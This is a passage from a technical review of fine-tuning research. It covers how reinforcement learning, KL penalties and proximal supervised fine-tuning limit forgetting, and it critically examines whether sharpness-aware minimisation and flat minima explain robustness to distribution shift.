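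The same idea explains why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. Suppose the model gives two correct answers to a question probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and gives wrong answers the other 0.4. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, changes their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, which is a divergence of 0.51 nats from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on a written solution that happens to use the second answer moves that answer's probability towards 1, where the model is also always right but the divergence is 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the fully correct model closest to the original. Their proof uses KL(fine-tuned ‖ original), the reverse of the divergence that was their best predictor.

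### The penalty or the model's own outputs?

The models in *RL's Razor* stayed close to the original without a KL penalty, so the paper doesn't show that adding one helps. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty separately. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and measured the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. The supervised models learned from answers by a larger Llama model. The table averages the results for the two largest models over the three training tasks, in percentage points.

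| Method | Gain on the new task | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.6 | 25.4 |
| REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | 24.7 | 0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to learning or forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Protection against forgetting came mainly from training on the model's own current outputs (on-policy data). Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. The two that trained on the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

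The outputs have to come from a fairly recent version of the model. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model for two epochs on correct answers it had generated before training, and it still forgot a lot. When they collected new answers at the start of each epoch, it forgot little or nothing. The KL explanation does not easily account for this, because the original model's correct answers are samples from the fully correct distribution closest to that model. One possible reason is that a model fits the particular answers in a fixed set instead of the distribution they came from. Chen and colleagues add that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

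*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SDFT, one of the newer methods that get on-policy data without a reward. The model is given a worked demonstration and acts as the teacher for a copy of itself that has not seen it. The copy trains on its own responses.

### Trust regions in supervised fine-tuning

These experiments don't show whether a penalty helps when the training answers come from a source other than the model, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested two trust regions in that setting. One is a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5. The other, proximal supervised fine-tuning (PSFT), uses the clipping rule from reinforcement learning. It divides the model's probability for each correct token by the probability that a recent copy of the model gives it. Once this ratio passes 1.28, the token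 contributes no gradient until the copy is updated. If the copy gives a token a probability of 0.10, the limit for the model's probability is 0.128.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B were fine-tuned on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table separates IFEval, which tests instruction following, from the other six benchmarks labelled out-of-domain, which cover science, general knowledge and truthfulness.

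| Method | Qwen, maths | Qwen, IFEval | Qwen, other six | Llama, maths | Llama, IFEval | Llama, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.0 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 20.1 | 78.1 | 48.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.0 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 53.3 |
| With KL penalty | 47.1 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 51.8 |
| PSFT | 47.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 35.9 | 69.8 | 57.5 |
| PSFT after ordinary fine-tuning | 48.2 | 55.1 | 59.1 | 38.4 | 33.1 | 56.9 |

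Almost all the forgetting was on IFEval, where PSFT prevented most of it but scored about one point lower in mathematics. Every method improved on the original model on the other six benchmarks, so these scores mainly measure how well longer reasoning transfers to other subjects. On these six, PSFT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.8 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama. The last row suggests that the damage to instruction following happens early, since a short period of ordinary fine-tuning was enough to cause it and PSFT did not reverse it.

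The choice of reference model mattered as much as it did for the penalties described earlier. When Zhu and colleagues kept the copy fixed at the original Qwen model, IFEval rose to 76.5, but the score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 11.3 to 13.0. Updating the copy every four steps gave 22.5 in mathematics, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, and 72.1 on IFEval. A moving reference does not limit the total change, so it does not guarantee the good retention seen in these runs. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) introduces a moving target with a proven limit on the KL divergence of each iteration, but this does not guarantee retention either.

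The KL penalty's poor result may reflect its single coefficient. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that a well-chosen KL penalty greatly reduces forgetting without slowing learning. Its recommended method combines the penalty with approximate replay, which mixes in data similar to what the model saw before. Replay adds inputs from outside the new task, which a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data does not cover.

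Another variant, from *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), restrains the gradient for tokens to which the model currently assigns a probability below a threshold, and uses the ordinary loss for the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning uses −ln p for every token, so the gradient with respect to p is larger for less likely tokens, with a magnitude of 100 at a probability of 0.01 and 2 at 0.5.

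Better data may make some of these changes unnecessary. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that unmodified supervised fine-tuning generalises well when the prompts are varied and the answers include reasoning. A trust-region method that beats unmodified fine-tuning on narrow data may therefore have a smaller advantage on data of this kind.

### Time and memory at billions of weights

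In full fine-tuning, SAM doubles the computation and needs extra memory for either the weight perturbation or a copy of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the copy takes 14 GB. Bahri and colleagues reduced the extra time to about 25% by computing the perturbation from a quarter of each batch. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that running SAM's two passes in parallel also saves time but takes more memory, and that most of the more efficient versions of SAM have not been tested on fine-tuning.

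Flat-LoRA avoids most of this extra time and memory use. Fine-tuning Llama 2-7B on a single consumer graphics card took 7 hours 22 minutes and 23.49 GB of memory with LoRA, and 7 hours 33 minutes and 23.61 GB with Flat-LoRA.

Using SAM late in pre-training also takes fairly little extra compute. The 50 billion tokens in the OLMo experiment were about 1% of the model's total, so doubling the compute for that stage adds about 1% to the whole. Only a developer who controls pre-training can do this, but everyone who later fine-tunes the model benefits.

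A KL penalty requires an extra forward pass and memory for the reference model, another 14 GB for 7 billion weights. LoRA removes the need for a separate copy when the reference is the pre-trained model, because switching off the adapter gives the original predictions. On-policy training takes more compute because the model generates its own training data. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers to every prompt, while a version from Chen and colleagues uses less compute by generating new answers only once per epoch.

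## Whether flatness explains robustness to shift

SAM has often improved accuracy on unfamiliar images and languages, usually by a few points at most, and researchers tend to credit flatness for the gains. That explanation depends on three claims: flat solutions do better than sharp ones under distribution shift, SAM finds flatter solutions than ordinary training does, and SAM's gains come from that flatness. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true. For example, SAM might find flatter solutions but improve accuracy for an unrelated reason.

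### Sharpness and error in fine-tuned models

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest test of whether flat solutions do better. It compares the adaptive sharpness of several hundred networks with their errors. The main measure is the largest rise in training loss that can result from changing each weight by a small fraction of its own size (0.2% for the fine-tuned image models). The paper also measures the average rise under random changes, and repeats both measurements with each model's scores normalised to a standard size.

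They report Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here a correlation of 1 would mean that the flatter model in every pair makes fewer errors, and −1 that it makes more.

One set of 72 models consisted of CLIP and 71 versions that another group had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings. The shifted test sets were ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings), ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because image models misclassify them) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions).

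| Measure of sharpness (radius) | ImageNet | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, normalised (0.002) | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Worst case, not normalised (0.002) | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| Average, normalised (0.001) | −0.03 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Average, normalised (0.004) | −0.19 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

By the measure in the top row, sharpness had almost no relation to error on ImageNet, and the flatter model made more errors on ImageNet-A in about 70% of pairs. Chance does not explain the ImageNet-A result, because if sharpness and error were unrelated, their correlation across 72 models would typically be within about 0.08 of zero. In the bottom row, however, flatness had a weak relation to lower error on two of the shifted sets.

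The second set consisted of 50 BERT models that another group had fine-tuned on MNLI with identical settings except for the random seed, which determined the new head's starting weights and the order of the data. The models were about equally accurate on new MNLI pairs, but their accuracy varied widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. On the part of HANS that tests this shortcut, error ranged from about 45% to 95%.

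Sharpness did not predict which BERT models would take the shortcut. In the main comparison, the highest correlation was 0.04, for MNLI itself. The correlations between worst-case sharpness and error on HANS were all slightly negative, from −0.07 to −0.24; chance alone would typically give values within about 0.1 of zero. For sharpness measured under random changes to the weights, the correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.24.

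The correlation between sharpness and error under shift can change sign from one set of models to another. For 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, average sharpness with normalised scores correlated positively with error on every shifted test set (0.29 to 0.44). For similar models pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned, the correlations were −0.06 to −0.25.

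Some smaller studies do find that flatter models are more accurate under shift. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, trained small networks on handwritten digits rotated by several angles and tested them on an angle left out of training. Across four training methods, including SWAD but not SAM, flatter networks were more accurate on the unseen angle. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports significant correlations between sharpness and error on five of six out-of-domain datasets. But in that study SAM improved accuracy and generally lowered sharpness, so the correlations could come from some other difference between SAM and Adam.

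### The learning rate as a confounder

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the CLIP result, because a high rate tends to produce a flat solution. On the loss ½hw², which has curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, so training cannot settle there. This limit on h is 200 for η = 0.01 and 20 for η = 0.1. Noise from small batches also tends to lead to flat solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that this noise aligns with the curvature of the loss, which helps SGD escape sharp minima in particular.

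A high learning rate also changes the pre-trained features more. CLIP's original features, learned from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, are more robust to shift than features adapted to ImageNet alone. The models fine-tuned at higher rates made more errors on the shifted test sets. The learning rate can therefore make flatness look harmful even if flatness itself does no harm.

For example, suppose two models trained at a low learning rate have sharpness 5 and 6 and errors of 40% and 41%. Two others, trained at a high learning rate, have sharpness 1 and 2 and errors of 50% and 51%. At each learning rate, the flatter model makes fewer errors. But across all four models, the Kendall rank correlation between sharpness and error is −0.33, because the flatter model makes more errors in four of the six pairs.

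The CLIP models do not fall into clear groups by learning rate, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not check whether the relation reverses within groups. In a more controlled experiment, they trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, SAM radius and augmentation. Among ResNets with the same augmentation, flatter networks had lower in-distribution error. This too may reflect the learning rate, since a high rate often helps a ResNet trained from scratch. On corrupted images, they tried 48 combinations of sharpness measure and radius, and no correlation over all the ResNets or all the transformers exceeded 0.24.

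The learning rate cannot explain the BERT result, because it was the same for all of those models. Sharpness may have varied too little across random seeds to reveal a relation, although error on HANS varied widely.

### Why the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also use a simple model, the diagonal linear network, to argue that no single measure of sharpness can predict generalisation for all data. The network multiplies each input xᵢ by two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, and adds up the results, so it is a linear model with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. A good solution has a small sum of absolute coefficients if only a few inputs matter, but the size of the largest coefficient is a better guide if many inputs matter about equally.

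With the nudges scaled to cancel any rescaling of uᵢ against vᵢ, and with uncorrelated inputs of equal size, adaptive sharpness near a minimum is

- average case: |β₁| + |β₂| + …
- worst case: the largest |βᵢ|

Suppose one network has coefficients (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.6). The first is flatter by average sharpness (1 versus 1.2), but the second is flatter by worst-case sharpness (0.6 versus 1). The better choice depends on whether the second input matters.

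Strictly, only one set of coefficients can fit the data with inputs of this kind, so the formulas are approximate when many sets fit. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 such networks on data with 200 inputs, of which only a tenth mattered. The average measure closely followed the sum of the coefficients, and its rank correlation with test loss was about 0.8. The average and worst-case measures could rank the networks in opposite orders.

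A classifier can also lower its sharpness by becoming more confident, as Singh and colleagues' language models did, and adaptive sharpness does not correct for this. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 2.2, and a sigmoid turns the score w × 1 into a probability of 0.9 for the correct label. The curvature of the log loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Adaptive sharpness in effect multiplies this by w², which gives 0.43. Doubling w changes no decisions, but it raises the probability to 0.988 and lowers the adaptive value to 0.23. Normalising the scores removes this effect, so Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness with and without normalisation.

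### Does SAM find flatter solutions?

A correlation across a pool of models does not show what SAM does. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) point out in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that the question of correlation is ill-defined without specifying which models to compare. The CLIP models differed in learning rate and other ordinary settings, but a practitioner considering SAM wants to know what happens when they add it and keep the learning rate fixed. SAM could make models both flatter and more robust in that comparison, even though flatter models did worse in the CLIP pool.

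*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) hypothesises that a robot-control model will follow instructions better in new pairings of scene and instruction if it is fine-tuned to lower sharpness than ordinary fine-tuning reaches.

SAM's solutions are usually flatter on the training data by a standard measure, as in Foret and colleagues' experiments. The result can differ on other data. When Sherborne and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, SAM lowered sharpness in English but raised it in the unseen languages.

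The relationship between flatness and robustness can also depend on how flatness is measured. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image networks from the same random seeds with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. All three often led to sharper solutions, even by measures that do not change when the network is rescaled. The sharper networks still tended to be more accurate and more robust to corrupted images.

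That finding conflicts with *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), which attributes the robustness gained from augmentation to flatter solutions. The conflict is more about why augmentation helps than whether it does, since augmentation also trains the network on more varied images, which could improve robustness regardless of flatness.

Differences in confidence may explain part of Mason-Williams and colleagues' result. One of their measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, multiplies each weight by its gradient, so it shrinks as a network becomes more certain of its training examples. Regularised networks are often less certain, which would make them look sharper by this measure. Another measure averages the change in loss at a two-hundredth of SAM's radius, whereas SAM targets the worst loss at the full radius. SAM may therefore reduce the sharpness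 it targets while leaving these other measures unchanged or higher.

### Networks that are equally flat but not equally good

A direct test of whether flatness explains robustness would vary flatness alone. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe a related experiment by Han and colleagues (2025) on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the general rule. Preventing the network from becoming flatter made it harder to get past memorisation. This suggests that flatness can matter, although grokking concerns new examples of the same task rather than distribution shift.

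Wen and colleagues used proofs to ask whether flatness is enough. Each input in their task is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. They studied small networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and measured sharpness as the sum of the curvatures in all directions. When a network fits n training examples exactly under squared error, that sum equals

(2/n) × the sum over training examples of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

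where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Only the training inputs appear in this formula, so a network can behave very differently elsewhere without becoming any sharper.

If the hidden units have biases, one of the flattest possible networks memorises the data. It gives each training example its own hidden unit, which switches on only for that example, and it outputs zero for everything else. Another network uses four hidden units to detect the four sign combinations of the first two numbers, and is right on every input. For d = 30, both have a sharpness of about 22.3, the lowest that any network can reach while fitting the data. With 100 training examples, the memorising network is right on only about one in ten million of the possible inputs.

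The table shows how small changes to the network affect the results. In the experiments, Wen and colleagues used SAM with one example per batch, which favours a low sum of curvatures.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

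In networks with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. In networks with simplified layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden values to a common length, a network that memorises its training data is again among the flattest, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Because these two solutions are equally flat, something other than flatness must have led SAM to the better one.

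*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) gives further counterexamples for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. In this setting, some flat solutions fail to generalise while some sharp ones generalise perfectly, and SAM can also generalise poorly.

These counterexamples refute the general claim that flatness guarantees good generalisation. They do not show how often such cases occur in large pre-trained networks, and none involves distribution shift. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce, which would matter for fine-tuning on a small dataset.

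### Balancing easy and hard features

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, propose an explanation of SAM's gains that does not depend on flatness. Training data often contain several features that predict the label. Ordinary training tends to learn the easiest one well and neglect the rest, because the loss is already low once the easy feature is learned. If that feature stops being reliable on unfamiliar data, the model has few other well-learned features to use. They argue that SAM keeps learning the harder features.

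To show how, they simplify SAM so that it nudges only the last layer. Let Φₑ and Φₕ be the values that the network computes for an easy and a hard feature, and let vₑ and vₕ be their weights in the last layer. For one example with label y (1 or −1), the gradient that trains the features is, apart from its sign,

σ(−y(vₑΦₑ + vₕΦₕ)) × (vₑ∇Φₑ + vₕ∇Φₕ)

where σ is the sigmoid. The first factor determines how much the example counts, and it is small when the model already classifies the example confidently. In the second factor, vₑ and vₕ determine how fast the network learns each feature.

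Suppose y = 1, the easy feature Φₑ = 2, the hard feature Φₕ = 0.5 and both weights are 1. The example counts for 0.076 in the gradient. SAM shifts the weights by a distance of 0.5 to raise the loss, which mostly reduces the weight on the easy feature because that feature contributes most to the correct answer. The weights become 0.51 and 0.88, and the example now counts for 0.187. The gradient reaching the hard feature grows from 0.076 to 0.164, while the gradient reaching the easy feature grows only to 0.096. SAM therefore learns both features faster from this example, but it speeds up the hard one much more.

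Springer and colleagues tested the two effects separately on artificial data with an easy linear feature and a hard spiral one. They replaced SAM with versions of ordinary training that changed either how much each example counted or how fast the network learned each feature. Each change improved learning of the hard feature, and the two together matched the simplified SAM. This is good evidence that the two effects caused the improvement in that setting, though the modified methods may also have produced flatter networks.

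Springer and colleagues then compared SAM with SGD on four image datasets, each with two features that predict the label in training. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the easy feature is hair colour and the hard one is gender. In Waterbirds, the easy feature is the bird and the hard one is the background. The other two datasets pair digits with photographs (CIFAR-MNIST) or clothing (FMNIST-MNIST). To measure how well each network had learned a feature, they retrained its last layer on data in which the two features were unrelated. The error rates are in the table.

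| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

The CelebA and Waterbirds networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, so those results are directly relevant to fine-tuning. The improvement on CelebA's hard feature is well outside the variation across four runs, but the hard-feature gains on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST are within it.

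On Waterbirds, SAM improved the features for both the bird and the background, which is the spurious feature. Better features make the model easier to adapt afterwards, but they do not guarantee that the original last layer will use the right ones. Retraining that layer requires data in which the features occur separately, which a zero-shot test does not provide.

### Bounds for shifted data

The bound that motivates SAM covers only new data from the training distribution. Extending it to shifted data requires a reason why a model that tolerates changes in its weights should also tolerate changes in the data. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) proves one such link, in which a flat minimum keeps its low loss on a set of perturbed distributions, and a larger flat region allows distributions further from the original.

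*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that nudging CLIP's weights in a harmful direction moved the features of ordinary images in much the same way as real distribution shift does. This supports using such nudges to imitate a shift, but it does not prove that training against them protects against a real one.

Zou and colleagues derive a bound that links sharpness to error on shifted data. They divide all possible examples into K cells and let ε be the most that the loss can differ between a training example and any other example in the same cell. If M is the largest possible loss and n is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

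target error ≤ training error + M × d + 2ε + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ))/n)

The distance d is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the share of training examples and the share of target examples in each cell. If the training data are split 50–50 between two cells and the target data 80–20, d is 0.6. A shift that moves examples only within their cells gives d = 0. Larger cells therefore reduce d, but they tend to increase ε.

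In the toy model of fine-tuning, the training input is (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input is (0, 1). If the two inputs are in different cells, d is 2 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. If they share a cell, ε must be at least the difference in loss between them, so the bound is useful only if there is separate evidence that ε is small.

Zou and colleagues use sharpness for that purpose. They define it as the squared length of the weights times the sum of the curvatures, and prove that ε is at most a constant times this sharpness plus another term. The proof applies to a network with one hidden layer of random, fixed ReLUs, where training changes only the last layer. It assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the input inside each cell, and that the worst training example in each cell is close to a point where the loss is lowest. Under these assumptions, the result holds only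 with a probability that depends on the inputs. By their formula, this probability is about 0.2 when an input has many dimensions and its squared length equals that number of dimensions, and it approaches 1 for much longer inputs.

The bound is also loose. One of the paper's experiments uses K = 1,000 and n = 500. With δ = 0.05, the last term alone is then five times the largest possible loss, and reducing it to that loss would take more than 12,500 examples. Zou and colleagues show that their bound is tighter than an older one and follows changes in the shift, but it does not guarantee useful accuracy at these values.

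Their regression experiment, which they present as support for the theory, has a simpler explanation. They trained linear models with different penalties on large weights, then rotated the correct coefficients by an angle α to simulate a shift. Models with a stronger penalty had lower sharpness and lower error under large shifts. But a stronger penalty actually raises the curvature in this model, and sharpness falls only because the weights shrink. If a model's coefficients are c times the original correct ones, its squared error after the rotation is proportional to

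1 + c² − 2c cos α

When α is 180°, the error is 4 for c = 1 and 2.25 for c = 0.5. The model with c = 0.5 does better because its predictions are closer to zero, so it is less wrong when the right answers are reversed.

Schapiro and Zhao derive a different bound, which applies to any network whose loss changes at a limited rate with its inputs, labels and weights. It measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In their Color MNIST test, adding 1 to each of the 784 pixels moves every image by √784 = 28. For a model with weights θ′ on the target data and θ on the source data, the bound is

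target error ≤ source error + sampling term + sharpness on the target + O(‖θ′ − θ‖ + W)

The O(…) omits constants that depend on how fast the loss can change. The bound uses sharpness on the target data, which may not be small even if SAM finds a flat minimum on the source data.

The sharpness term does not tighten the bound, even when it is small. Schapiro and Zhao's assumptions about the loss already imply that the errors on the two distributions differ by at most O(‖θ′ − θ‖ + W), so leaving out the sharpness and sampling terms would give a tighter bound from the same assumptions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect flatter models to do better under shift, though this is not evidence against SAM.

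The same problem affects their bound for gradual adaptation, in which a model labels and learns from T intermediate domains in turn. An earlier bound for ordinary self-training, by Wang and colleagues (2022), includes a sampling error that grows as T/√n, where n is now the number of examples per domain, and T times the average shift between neighbouring domains. Schapiro and Zhao apply their one-shift bound at every stage, which adds T times the average sharpness and T times the average change in the weights. With ten stages and an average sharpness of 0.05, the sharpness alone adds 0.5 to the bound, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

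Their analysis also adds a term for the size of the weights and slightly worsens the logarithmic factors. As n and T grow, the sampling error follows the same rate as for ordinary self-training, T/√n + 1/√(nT) up to logarithmic factors. The new bound is therefore no better asymptotically, and it is looser for any finite amount of data.

Schapiro and Zhao acknowledge this and suggest analysing the particular solutions that SAM finds instead of every model in a class. They propose that a tighter analysis could use other properties of these solutions, including the balanced features that Springer and colleagues describe. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points to a related limit in the in-distribution case, where a bound that covers all minima below a sharpness threshold becomes vacuous if the threshold is too high.
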